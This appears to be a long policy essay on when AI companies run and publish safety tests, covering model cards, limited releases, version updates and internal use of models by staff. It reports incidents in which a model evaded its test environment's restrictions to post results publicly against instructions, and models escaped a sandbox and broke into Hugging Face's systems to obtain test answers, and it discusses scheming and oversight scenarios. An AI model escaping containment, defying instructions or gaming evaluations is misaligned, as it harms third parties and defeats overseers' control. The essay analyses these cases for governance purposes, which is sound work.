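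A commenter on the newsletter thezvi gave Google credit for publishing its safety results with the release this time, but was disappointed by how little it disclosed about external testing. The commenter argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts in a company's account, which is perhaps the best argument for the third demand.

Google took extra time for safety evaluations and testers' comments before offering one part of the release, Deep Think, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Deep Think is a mode in which the model reasons for longer. In this case, Google acted as if paying customers' access should wait for tests.

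PauseAI UK's organisers have pointed out that the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after their letter. The timing is suggestive, but Google did not connect the two. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Another plausible explanation is therefore that the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse from the company's usual practice, which it resumed with the next model.

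On 11 December, Isaac and Larter announced a new agreement with the institute. The agreement covers shared access to Google's models and data, joint publications, and research on subjects such as monitoring how AI systems reason. They did not define deployment or give a schedule for testing or a deadline for reports.

Google disclosed less about the next model in the series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026, reported that the company had run a full set of dangerous-capability tests and summarised the results in a table. It did not mention outside testers. For more detail on the evaluations, it referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which was three months old and concerned the previous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that readers got only a quick summary of these tests.

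Google DeepMind's list of model cards makes it hard to measure how promptly Google now publishes them. The list has no release dates and gives only the latest date for each card, which may be that of a revision. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, more than ten weeks after the first version came out. A reader relying on that date would calculate that the public waited 94 days for a card, when the actual wait was 22 days. The list dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card 19 February 2026 and the card for Gemini 4 Argon, a later flagship model, 13 October 2026. The same problem could make a prompt card for Argon look late.

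The list also had no card for Gemini 4 Neon on 23 November 2026, five days after Google released the model. Google may have published one elsewhere or added it to the list since.

### Proposals for a fixed review period

Neither the protesters nor the parliamentarians asked for a minimum amount of testing. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed that industry standards or regulation could require a minimum duration for evaluating frontier models before deployment, including the time that outside researchers and auditors have access. They did not say how long it should be.

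A minimum testing period would address rushed testing, which the letter's demands do not. A company could name its testers, publish the dates and release its report on time after giving those testers only three days with the model. The public would know that the testing had been brief, but the company would have broken no rule.

Shevlane and colleagues also warned developers against promising customers or investors a firm release date for a model. A company with a fixed launch date has a strong reason to cut testing short if training finishes late. A minimum review period would force it to delay the launch instead.

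However, their account of safe deployment makes a fixed review period harder to design. They expected developers to release models gradually and to learn about safety from small early deployments. If the review had to end before anyone outside the company used the model, it could not include this evidence. Allowing small releases during the review would solve that problem, but regulators would then have to decide how small those releases must be.

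Hassabis, to whom PauseAI UK had addressed its letter, proposed his own scheme in July 2026. Business Standard reported that AI companies would initially volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis thought this could later become mandatory. Reviewers would test for cybersecurity and biological threats and for attempts by AI agents to get around safety guardrails, and would update the tests every quarter. The scheme would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer published the weights, but would exempt non-frontier models developed by startups and universities.

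The 30 days matched the period in the previous month's American executive order, but the order counted back from the first release to trusted partners, while Hassabis spoke only of release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later proposed a different kind of trigger, under which a developer would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the longest access that Charnock and colleagues found outside evaluators had been given. Hassabis, like the drafters of the order, made 30 days a maximum, which would not require any company to match the best current practice. A 30-day minimum would give most evaluators far more time than they have had.

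Whether a company met even a firm minimum would depend on what counts as release. The company in the hypothetical timetable would meet a 30-day minimum if release meant the public preview, but not if it meant access for the first selected customers.

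## Limited previews, new versions and models called non-frontier

Companies have also released models only to selected users, presented new models as updates of old ones, and argued that a model was not a frontier model. Like the "experimental" label Google put on Gemini 2.5 Pro, these descriptions can put a release outside a promise to test before deployment, but they are harder to dispute because they are often accurate.

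### Access for a limited group

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, for paying users in February 2025. It published the tool's safety report 22 days later. This delay was an exception, since OpenAI published same-day reports for GPT-5 and other recent launches, according to TIME.

A paywall limits how many people use a tool, but not who they are, so OpenAI had probably deployed deep research at launch under the definition the British parliamentarians later proposed. But a company that counted only a release to free users as deployment would have had no obligations to meet on launch day.

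Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, then its strongest model, much more tightly. When the company announced it on 28 October 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that "some trusted cyber defenders" would get access that week and other partners would follow (quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google opened the model to developers and to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 10 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供* (2026). Carbon was therefore closed to the public for 13 days after the announcement, though it was already in use outside Google.

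Google DeepMind titled its October announcement "Our next frontier model" and the November one "Gemini 4 Carbon is now available". The second title implies that the model was not available in October, but its first users were already doing real work with it. Google said they had quickly found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to a program's makers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. The group may have been large. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Google planned to extend access through its Fairwind Program, which has 650 partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike. It is unclear how many of them had Carbon before 10 November.

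Google published some safety results on the first day of Gemini 4 Carbon's limited release, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) lists several of them. During coding work with Google's own teams, Carbon triggered almost 80% fewer alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions than Argon, the model Google had released two weeks earlier. In one outside test, Carbon resisted every attempt to hijack it with instructions hidden in material it was reading. None of the listed results covers biological or chemical weapons. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Google was also taking part in the voluntary American scheme for testing models before release, but gives no dates for any government test of Carbon.

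It is harder to establish when Carbon got a model card, because Google DeepMind's list of cards is a poor guide. The list had no entry for Carbon when its newest entry was dated 5 November, eight days into the limited release. But it also had no entry for Gemini 4 Neon, although Google's launch post of 18 November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, refers readers to a model card. Google therefore probably published the Neon card on launch day without adding it to the list, and it may have done the same for Carbon. The Neon post also includes safety results, such as a 0.09% rate of misaligned actions in Google's tests of the model as an agent.

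Some restricted models may never reach the public. On 21 July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its small Flash model with extra training in finding and fixing security flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, and Google published neither its selection criteria nor a general release date, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program and released a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google limited this version to trusted defenders because it has looser cybersecurity safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

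If deployment means public access, Google has not deployed either of these models, so a duty to test before deployment would not yet apply. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no separate entry for either one. The card for the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't mention the Cyber version, so its results on refusing harmful requests describe the ordinary model, which has stricter safeguards than the version the defenders received. Bankston's 2025 warning about adapted versions applies here too.

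Google has good reasons for releasing models this way. Popa and Flynn (2026), announcing the first Cyber model, wrote that AI agents were becoming able to find vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible response. A limited trial also reveals faults while few people are exposed to them. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026), Google DeepMind said that feedback from Carbon's first users would help it "iterate on guardrails" before it expanded access.

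That is a good argument for finishing the safeguards later, but a weaker one for delaying tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company needs those results to decide who can safely have the model. Google evidently had some of these results in October, when it advertised Carbon's score of 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Argon had scored 42.0%.

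### When a new version needs new tests

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, and versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 followed at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google had commercial reasons to hurry, because demand from developers was growing quickly and Flash models take less computing power to modify than the larger Pro models, so several teams can try out changes at once.

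At this pace, a full round of safety tests for each version would take up much of the time between releases. The model cards are correspondingly brief. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the 3.6 card for the company's safety policies and approach to evaluating content safety. The 3.8 card refers them to the 3.7 card for the same information, so they have to open at least three documents to find it. The first of the four cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), already referred readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash.

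This is inconvenient but mostly harmless, as long as the company has rerun the tests and left out only the description of the method. Google did rerun them for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It tested the model for the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework and published a table of the results, with a fuller report to follow "shortly". The model reached none of the critical capability levels, but it crossed the early-warning thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some of the experts who tried to misuse the model got accurate, usable information covering every step of both scenarios. Google judged the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it.

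Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the company's assessments found no "meaningful new capabilities" and no material improvement in the areas its framework covers, so Google relied on the 3.7 results to conclude that the new model was also unlikely to reach a critical level. The card gives neither the assessment scores nor the size of improvement that would count as material.

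There is a fair case for this approach. Expert testing for weapons risks is slow and expensive, and repeating it on a nearly identical model would probably reveal little. Google also ran some kind of comparison first, rather than just assuming that the two models were alike. If the comparison was sound, the money and the experts' time are better spent on models that have changed more.

The conclusion is less secure because Google's 2025 argument for relying on an earlier model's results applied to models under the early-warning thresholds, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was already over the threshold in two areas. The case for 3.8 therefore depended almost entirely on the finding that little had changed.

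Meanwhile, according to Shao, Google was telling customers that Gemini 3.8 Flash was better at software engineering, multi-step reasoning and working as an agent. The model passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into working code. Google had reported 65.3% for 3.7, though the two figures may come from different settings. Google also said that one of its teams had used the Cyber version to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, when such a discovery usually takes months. Better coding is relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research, both of which the framework covers, though it doesn't necessarily make a model much more dangerous. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Google's two descriptions of the model are consistent.

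Google did repeat its ordinary safety checks for 3.8, and the results show why fresh tests can be worthwhile even for a small update. In languages other than English, 3.8 did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 on an automated test of whether it followed Google's content rules. Google called this a slight regression, and its staff found that nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms or not serious. Still, the company would not have known this if it had reused the old results.

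A version's name is a bad guide to whether it needs testing of its own, because the company chooses the name. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a new label in June 2025 without changing the model. The time since the last release is not much better. Carbon, released only two weeks after Argon, scored almost 13 points higher on ExploitGym. Requiring new tests after any change to the weights would be a clear rule, but it would require as much work for a correction to the model's tone as for a large gain in hacking ability.

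Outsiders could easily check whether a company kept to a fixed schedule, such as testing every four months, which some critics of the parliamentarians' letter suggested. But under that schedule, Google could have released all four Flash models between two rounds of tests.

The remaining option is a rule based on how much the model has changed. Google applied roughly this rule to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the phrase "substantially modified" in California's law is an attempt at one. But a company has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short, standard set of tests for every version could solve this, with a full round whenever the scores rise by more than a stated amount. The company would have to publish both the scores and that amount, or outsiders would again have to take its word.

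It would also have to compare each version with the last one that went through full testing, not just the one before. Otherwise a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering full testing. Google did not have this problem with 3.8, because it had fully tested the model's immediate predecessor. The problem would arise if Google cleared the next model by comparing it only with 3.8.

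### Models called non-frontier

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report on the model. Nolan reported that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks.

The pledges support this defence better than they supported Google's "experimental" label. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so if GPT-4.1 was clearly weaker than o3, OpenAI could leave it out, whatever "deploying" means.

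The White House pledge of July 2023, which gives GPT-4 as an example of the "current industry frontier", is less favourable to OpenAI. If "current" meant the summer of 2023, the pledge covered GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4, and OpenAI owed a report. If the frontier moves forward with each new model, OpenAI did not owe one. The second reading seems more natural for a pledge about the most capable models, but the first is also reasonable because the pledge names particular models.

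OpenAI's argument also makes some sense in terms of risk, because a company that has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough to release has less reason to worry about what a weaker one can do. But a model that is weaker on many benchmarks may still be stronger at some tasks. Tests of o3 also cannot show how reliably GPT-4.1 refuses dangerous requests, since that depends on each model's own training and safeguards. A short report on GPT-4.1's refusals, with a reference to the o3 results for dangerous capabilities, would have addressed most of the concern with little extra work.

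A definition based on comparison also lets a model drop out of the pledge as the best models improve, even if it has the same dangerous abilities as last year's frontier model and can do just as much harm. Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on which models it is compared with. In early September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, but only tenth overall, according to Shao. It was therefore at Google's frontier but some way behind the industry's, though Google still published a card for it.

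Grok 4, by contrast, would have counted as a deployed frontier model under any of the definitions proposed so far. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and another signatory of the Seoul commitments, sold it to the public as a finished product and described it as pushing the frontier. The company released the model in July 2025 without a safety report. In this case, the gap in the pledge was that it set no deadline for the report.

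xAI did eventually publish one. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, at least 20 days after the release. But TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online some time after the date printed on it. The company has since published cards for other models, including xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April.

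The Grok 4 card shows why the delay mattered. xAI named the model's expert-level knowledge of biology as its greatest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the version in xAI's consumer app scored 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI wrote that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and rated the overall risk of misuse as low. It did not say when it ran the tests or switched on the filters, so readers can't tell from the card whether the filters were in place when the public began using Grok 4 in July.

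## Models used inside the company before release

The British parliamentarians wanted a model to count as deployed once the public could access it. That definition leaves out any earlier use by the company's own staff, which lasted 60 days in the invented timetable. Some models never reach the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that built them, and that a growing number might only ever be used there. A model that can do an AI researcher's job replaces the scarcest labour in the industry, so a company that is ahead may gain more by keeping such a model to itself than by selling it to competitors.

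Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

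*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, people worked more hours than the agents. People still made the most important decisions. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

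These figures cover work done with both released and unreleased models, and they don't show how much came from each. Anthropic's charts mark "internal access" to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release, so its staff had access to it earlier.

In 2023, a year before the Seoul commitments, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that even internal deployments of highly capable models could require evaluation first, especially if AI researchers and engineers used the models as coding assistants. Such a model could, for example, slip subtle vulnerabilities into the code it wrote. The point took up only one sentence of the paper, but people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the co-authors. It is therefore unlikely that the companies left internal use unclear in Seoul because nobody had thought of it.

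### What changes when the users are staff

The same model can pose quite different risks inside and outside the company. The table summarizes the comparison in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper.

| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, limits on use | Often fewer; some researchers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request |
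| Permissions | Metered and logged access through a fixed interface | May include reading private code, running programs, starting training runs and directing other AI systems |
| Tasks | Serving customers, with little access to the company's own systems | AI research, analysis of users' data, business strategy |
| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can notice problems | Outsiders know what the company chooses to disclose |

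Companies have a sensible reason to relax safeguards on models used internally. They know who their employees are and control the computers, so they worry less about a stranger asking for help with a pathogen. An employee could still misuse a model, or give it a harmful goal through careless instructions, but there are far fewer employees than customers.

That reasoning doesn't cover harm that starts with the model itself. A research agent might be able to change the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot can't do. The most important tests before staff use a model are therefore somewhat different from those before a launch. Weapons tests and checks on refusals mainly address what the public might do with a model. Before internal use, it is more important to know whether the model will stay within its instructions and whether it might sabotage its work.

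Apollo's primer focuses on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In one of its two main scenarios, a company automates its research with a model it doesn't know is scheming, and the model uses that position to gain resources and escape oversight. In the other, a company progresses so quickly in private that it gains enormous power before governments notice. Both scenarios are speculative, and the primer acknowledges that outsiders know little about internal use.

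A more ordinary argument for counting internal use, which doesn't depend on either scenario, is that what happens inside a company shapes what it later releases. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. Testing the released model on launch day can't examine the unreleased model that helped build it. They also point out that oversight in other dangerous industries starts before a product reaches the market. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

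### No launch day

It can be hard to say when internal deployment starts, because a model can come into regular use without anyone deciding to deploy it. For example, an engineer tries a new model on one bug, and a colleague asks for access. A team then connects the model to its test servers, and two months later the team depends on it.

The model may also change during those months. Customers want a stable version, but a company can keep retraining its internal model, copying it and connecting it to other systems. Kwon and Casper argue that these changes leave no natural checkpoints for assessment. Test results may soon apply only to a version that staff no longer use.

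Outsiders have to guess when a company's staff began using a model. OpenAI's September report charted daily AI spending per researcher, which rose steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guessed that this was when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He may be right, but spending kept climbing after OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments on 7 August.

Companies are better placed to name the date internal use began, because someone has to grant the access. Anthropic evidently knows when its staff got access to Mythos Preview. A rule that applied from first access, or from the first privileged task, would be a little arbitrary, but the company could follow it. The company would also need to repeat the assessment because the model keeps changing. Some American state laws already require regular reports on the risks of internal use.

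### Two disclosures in July 2026

OpenAI reported two sets of failures on consecutive days in July 2026, the first involving a model its staff were using and the second involving models being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods, the same model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. In one case, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted the results on a public website, where competitors in a programming contest copied its method.

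OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained it further and added a monitor that could interrupt its work. It then restored limited access. In a 2026 blog post, OpenAI called this a pause in "internal deployment", followed by "redeployment". That wording makes it harder to claim that "deploying", as the company used the word in Seoul two years earlier, excludes use by staff, though it doesn't establish what the company meant at the time.

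Counting internal use as deployment would not necessarily have prevented these failures, because OpenAI's existing tests missed the problem, but it might have revealed them sooner. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculated that OpenAI disclosed the website incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company publicised the model's success in mathematics.

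In a second, more serious disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had weakened the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure what they could do.

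One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first called another a "pre-release model", but a week later said it was an internal research prototype the company had never intended to release. If deployment means public access, a duty to test before deployment would never have applied to that prototype.

A duty to test models before deployment might not have helped, even if deployment included use by staff. The prototype broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation of the kind that duty would have required. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that evaluations can cause harm by exposing a model to the outside world.

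Better protection around the test would have been a more useful safeguard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was monitoring a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It later found its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. An internal team had noticed early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise how significant those signs were.

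A promise to test models before deployment therefore needs to come with a duty to contain and monitor them from training onwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and keeping the model from the public did not protect the company.

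### Testing, reporting and waiting

Apollo's primer recommends that companies test models for scheming before internal use and set up safeguards to control a model that might be scheming. It also recommends limiting each employee's access to what their job requires. One internal team would monitor how staff used the model, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy it internally.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws requiring frontier companies to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Because the proposals explicitly cover training and internal use, they would settle much of the argument about what counts as deployment.

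Apollo also wants companies to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. The card would describe the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Keeping it confidential would protect commercial secrets, but the public would have to trust that the agencies had read it carefully and could act on it.

The usefulness of a report depends on the rules for what it must contain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported independent audits of companies' risk reports but doubted that anyone could write requirements that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project similarly complained to Transformer that existing state laws require companies to publish more about their safety practices without setting a minimum standard for those practices.

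Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

This trigger depends on what a model is used for, not on who has access to it. On the first day, staff could use the new model to answer customers' emails but not to design its successor. This resembles the definition of internal deployment by "privileged tasks" and focuses on the use that worries Apollo most. But like any rule based on how much a model has changed, it requires someone to decide when a model is "much" more capable, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait.

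The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow over time. This is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the 14 days start when training ends. Anthropic can date that precisely, but outsiders can't see it, and the company may later train the same model further.

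Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some critics think this makes the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

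### Using a model in order to test it

Companies can object that they have to use a model to find out whether it is safe. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. Its prepared tests missed failures that appeared once staff used the model for long tasks, and OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. A rule banning all internal use until testing was complete would have delayed the discovery of those failures, perhaps until after a public release.

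But the same episode shows how an early rule could work. A company could run a first round of tests before anyone used the model for real work, then give a small group access under close monitoring. It would treat that period as part of the evaluation and review the results before giving more staff access or using the model to help develop its successor. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily. The rule would mainly add fixed decision points and a record that someone outside the company could check.

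Early restrictions do add work and cause delays. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August. It reported substantial engineering work and research delays.

However, a company can restrict one model and continue its work with others. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed. This makes the restriction less disruptive for the company, but it also limits what a waiting period can achieve, because a company could keep building the next model with the help of the previous one during Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

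Safety researchers have a particular need for early access because they study the most capable models. Amodei's exemption for safety work would largely meet that need. In Anthropic's trial, staff can use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, once the company has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use. That check matters because Apollo's scenario includes companies handing safety research to a scheming model.

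The exemption would be hard to police, though. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the long-running model to remember them better. This helped the model stay within its limits, but presumably would also make it better at long research projects. A company could honestly call that work safety research while also using it to build a more capable successor. Evaluators inside the company might be able to judge such cases, but thezvi reports that AI companies have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

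## How company safety frameworks say when testing is due

The Seoul signatories did not define "deploying", but each also promised to publish a safety framework, where it could have defined the term itself. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

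The published frameworks fill part of the gap. Google now defines "deployment", and OpenAI explains it mostly through examples. Anthropic tied its full tests to how much more capable a model had become, so the meaning of "deployment" mattered less. The table compares Google's and OpenAI's current documents with the Anthropic, Meta and xAI frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quoted many of these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

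| Framework | When testing is due | When safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model | Before external deployment; for some capabilities, also before high-risk use by staff |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Prior to deployment", including for some agents used only by staff | Before deployment at the "High" level; during development at "Critical" |
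| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Before deployment" | Before deployment, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | When a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed | When a model reaches a capability threshold |
| Meta | On "a first checkpoint", a saved version of the model | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
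| xAI (August 2025) | No timetable | xAI "may" shut a system down if its risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

### Google's definition

The glossary in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". Google promises to conduct a "critical capability assessment", which includes its tests for dangerous capabilities, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model.

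By this definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, when the public first got access, even though the release was labelled "experimental". The definition is broader than the one the British parliamentarians had asked for, because it also counts releases to selected customers. Google published the definition on 17 April 2026, almost eight months after their letter.

A footnote, however, allows Google to skip the assessment for "low-risk external deployments", which are small, private releases to particular groups, if an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The exception can apply even to a model that has reached a critical capability level, but Google then also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It is not obvious how the body would know that a model had reached such a level without an assessment, though earlier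 versions or lighter tests might give some indication.

Google gives no maximum size for a low-risk release. Releasing Gemini 4 Carbon to a few cyber defenders would probably qualify. The 650 partners in the Fairwind Program would be hard to describe as a small group, but Google decides whether a release qualifies.

Version 3.1 also changed Google's promise of a risk assessment "for" the first external deployment to a promise of one "prior to" that deployment. The earlier wording, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from version 3.0, also appears in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. It is looser because a company could argue that an assessment finished a week after launch was still "for" the launch, which "prior to" rules out.

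Google has loosened its rule for reassessing later versions of a model. Under version 3.0 of its framework, an updated model needed another risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now Google must also believe the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A much better model can therefore go without a new full assessment if Google thinks its earlier reasoning still holds. Google didn't need to apply this second condition to Gemini 3.8 Flash because it had found no material improvement.

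The new version sensibly protects against gradual change by having Google compare each model version with the last one that went through a full assessment. Google also defines a frontier model by comparison with its own other models, so it would still have to test its best model even if it fell behind competitors.

### Google's reviews of internal use

Google has separate rules for models that reach a critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) states that Google reviews a safety case before "external launches" of such a model. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models with advanced abilities in machine learning research.

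In version 3.1, Google based the trigger for reviews on what staff use a model for, instead of how widely they use it. The reviews now cover "high-risk internal deployments", in which staff use a model for work, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems, that could enable severe threats. This is probably a better trigger, since a small team with a powerful research agent may create more risk than thousands of employees using a model to summarise documents.

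For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, use by staff does not trigger these safeguards. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent employees from misusing a model in those areas.

Google's first critical level for AI research describes a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google can confirm that a model has reached this level only after its staff have used it for the work that the review should precede.

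Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to get earlier warning. It also introduced a lower "tracked" level for models whose stealth and awareness of their situation might let them undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk use by staff. But its only fixed deadline for the full set of capability tests is still the first external deployment, and before then it manages risk "as appropriate".

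### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no glossary, but its examples show that "deployment" can include use by staff. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers agents deployed "only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and existing models released under significantly different conditions, such as with downloadable weights. OpenAI had therefore been applying the word to internal use for more than a year when it described the "redeployment" of its long-running model in July 2026.

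OpenAI's framework requires every covered model to go through a set of automated tests before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or outside evaluations. The group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

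Giving a named group that decision is better than leaving nobody responsible for it. A fixed definition will always miss some cases, and the group can consider what a particular model can do. But for outsiders, the group's judgment is a poor substitute for a rule. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, while the public is promised information only about "major deployments". If the group decided a model was not covered, people outside the company might never find out.

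When safeguards are due depends on the danger. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against biological and chemical misuse before external deployment. For cyber capabilities at that level, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment".

For AI self-improvement, the framework's table of safeguards lists only security controls at the High level. A model reaches that level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is odd that the requirements are lightest here, because OpenAI would use such a model mostly inside the company. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model.

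AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for covering misalignment during internal deployment, which the old one barely addressed. But it argues that the framework is not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

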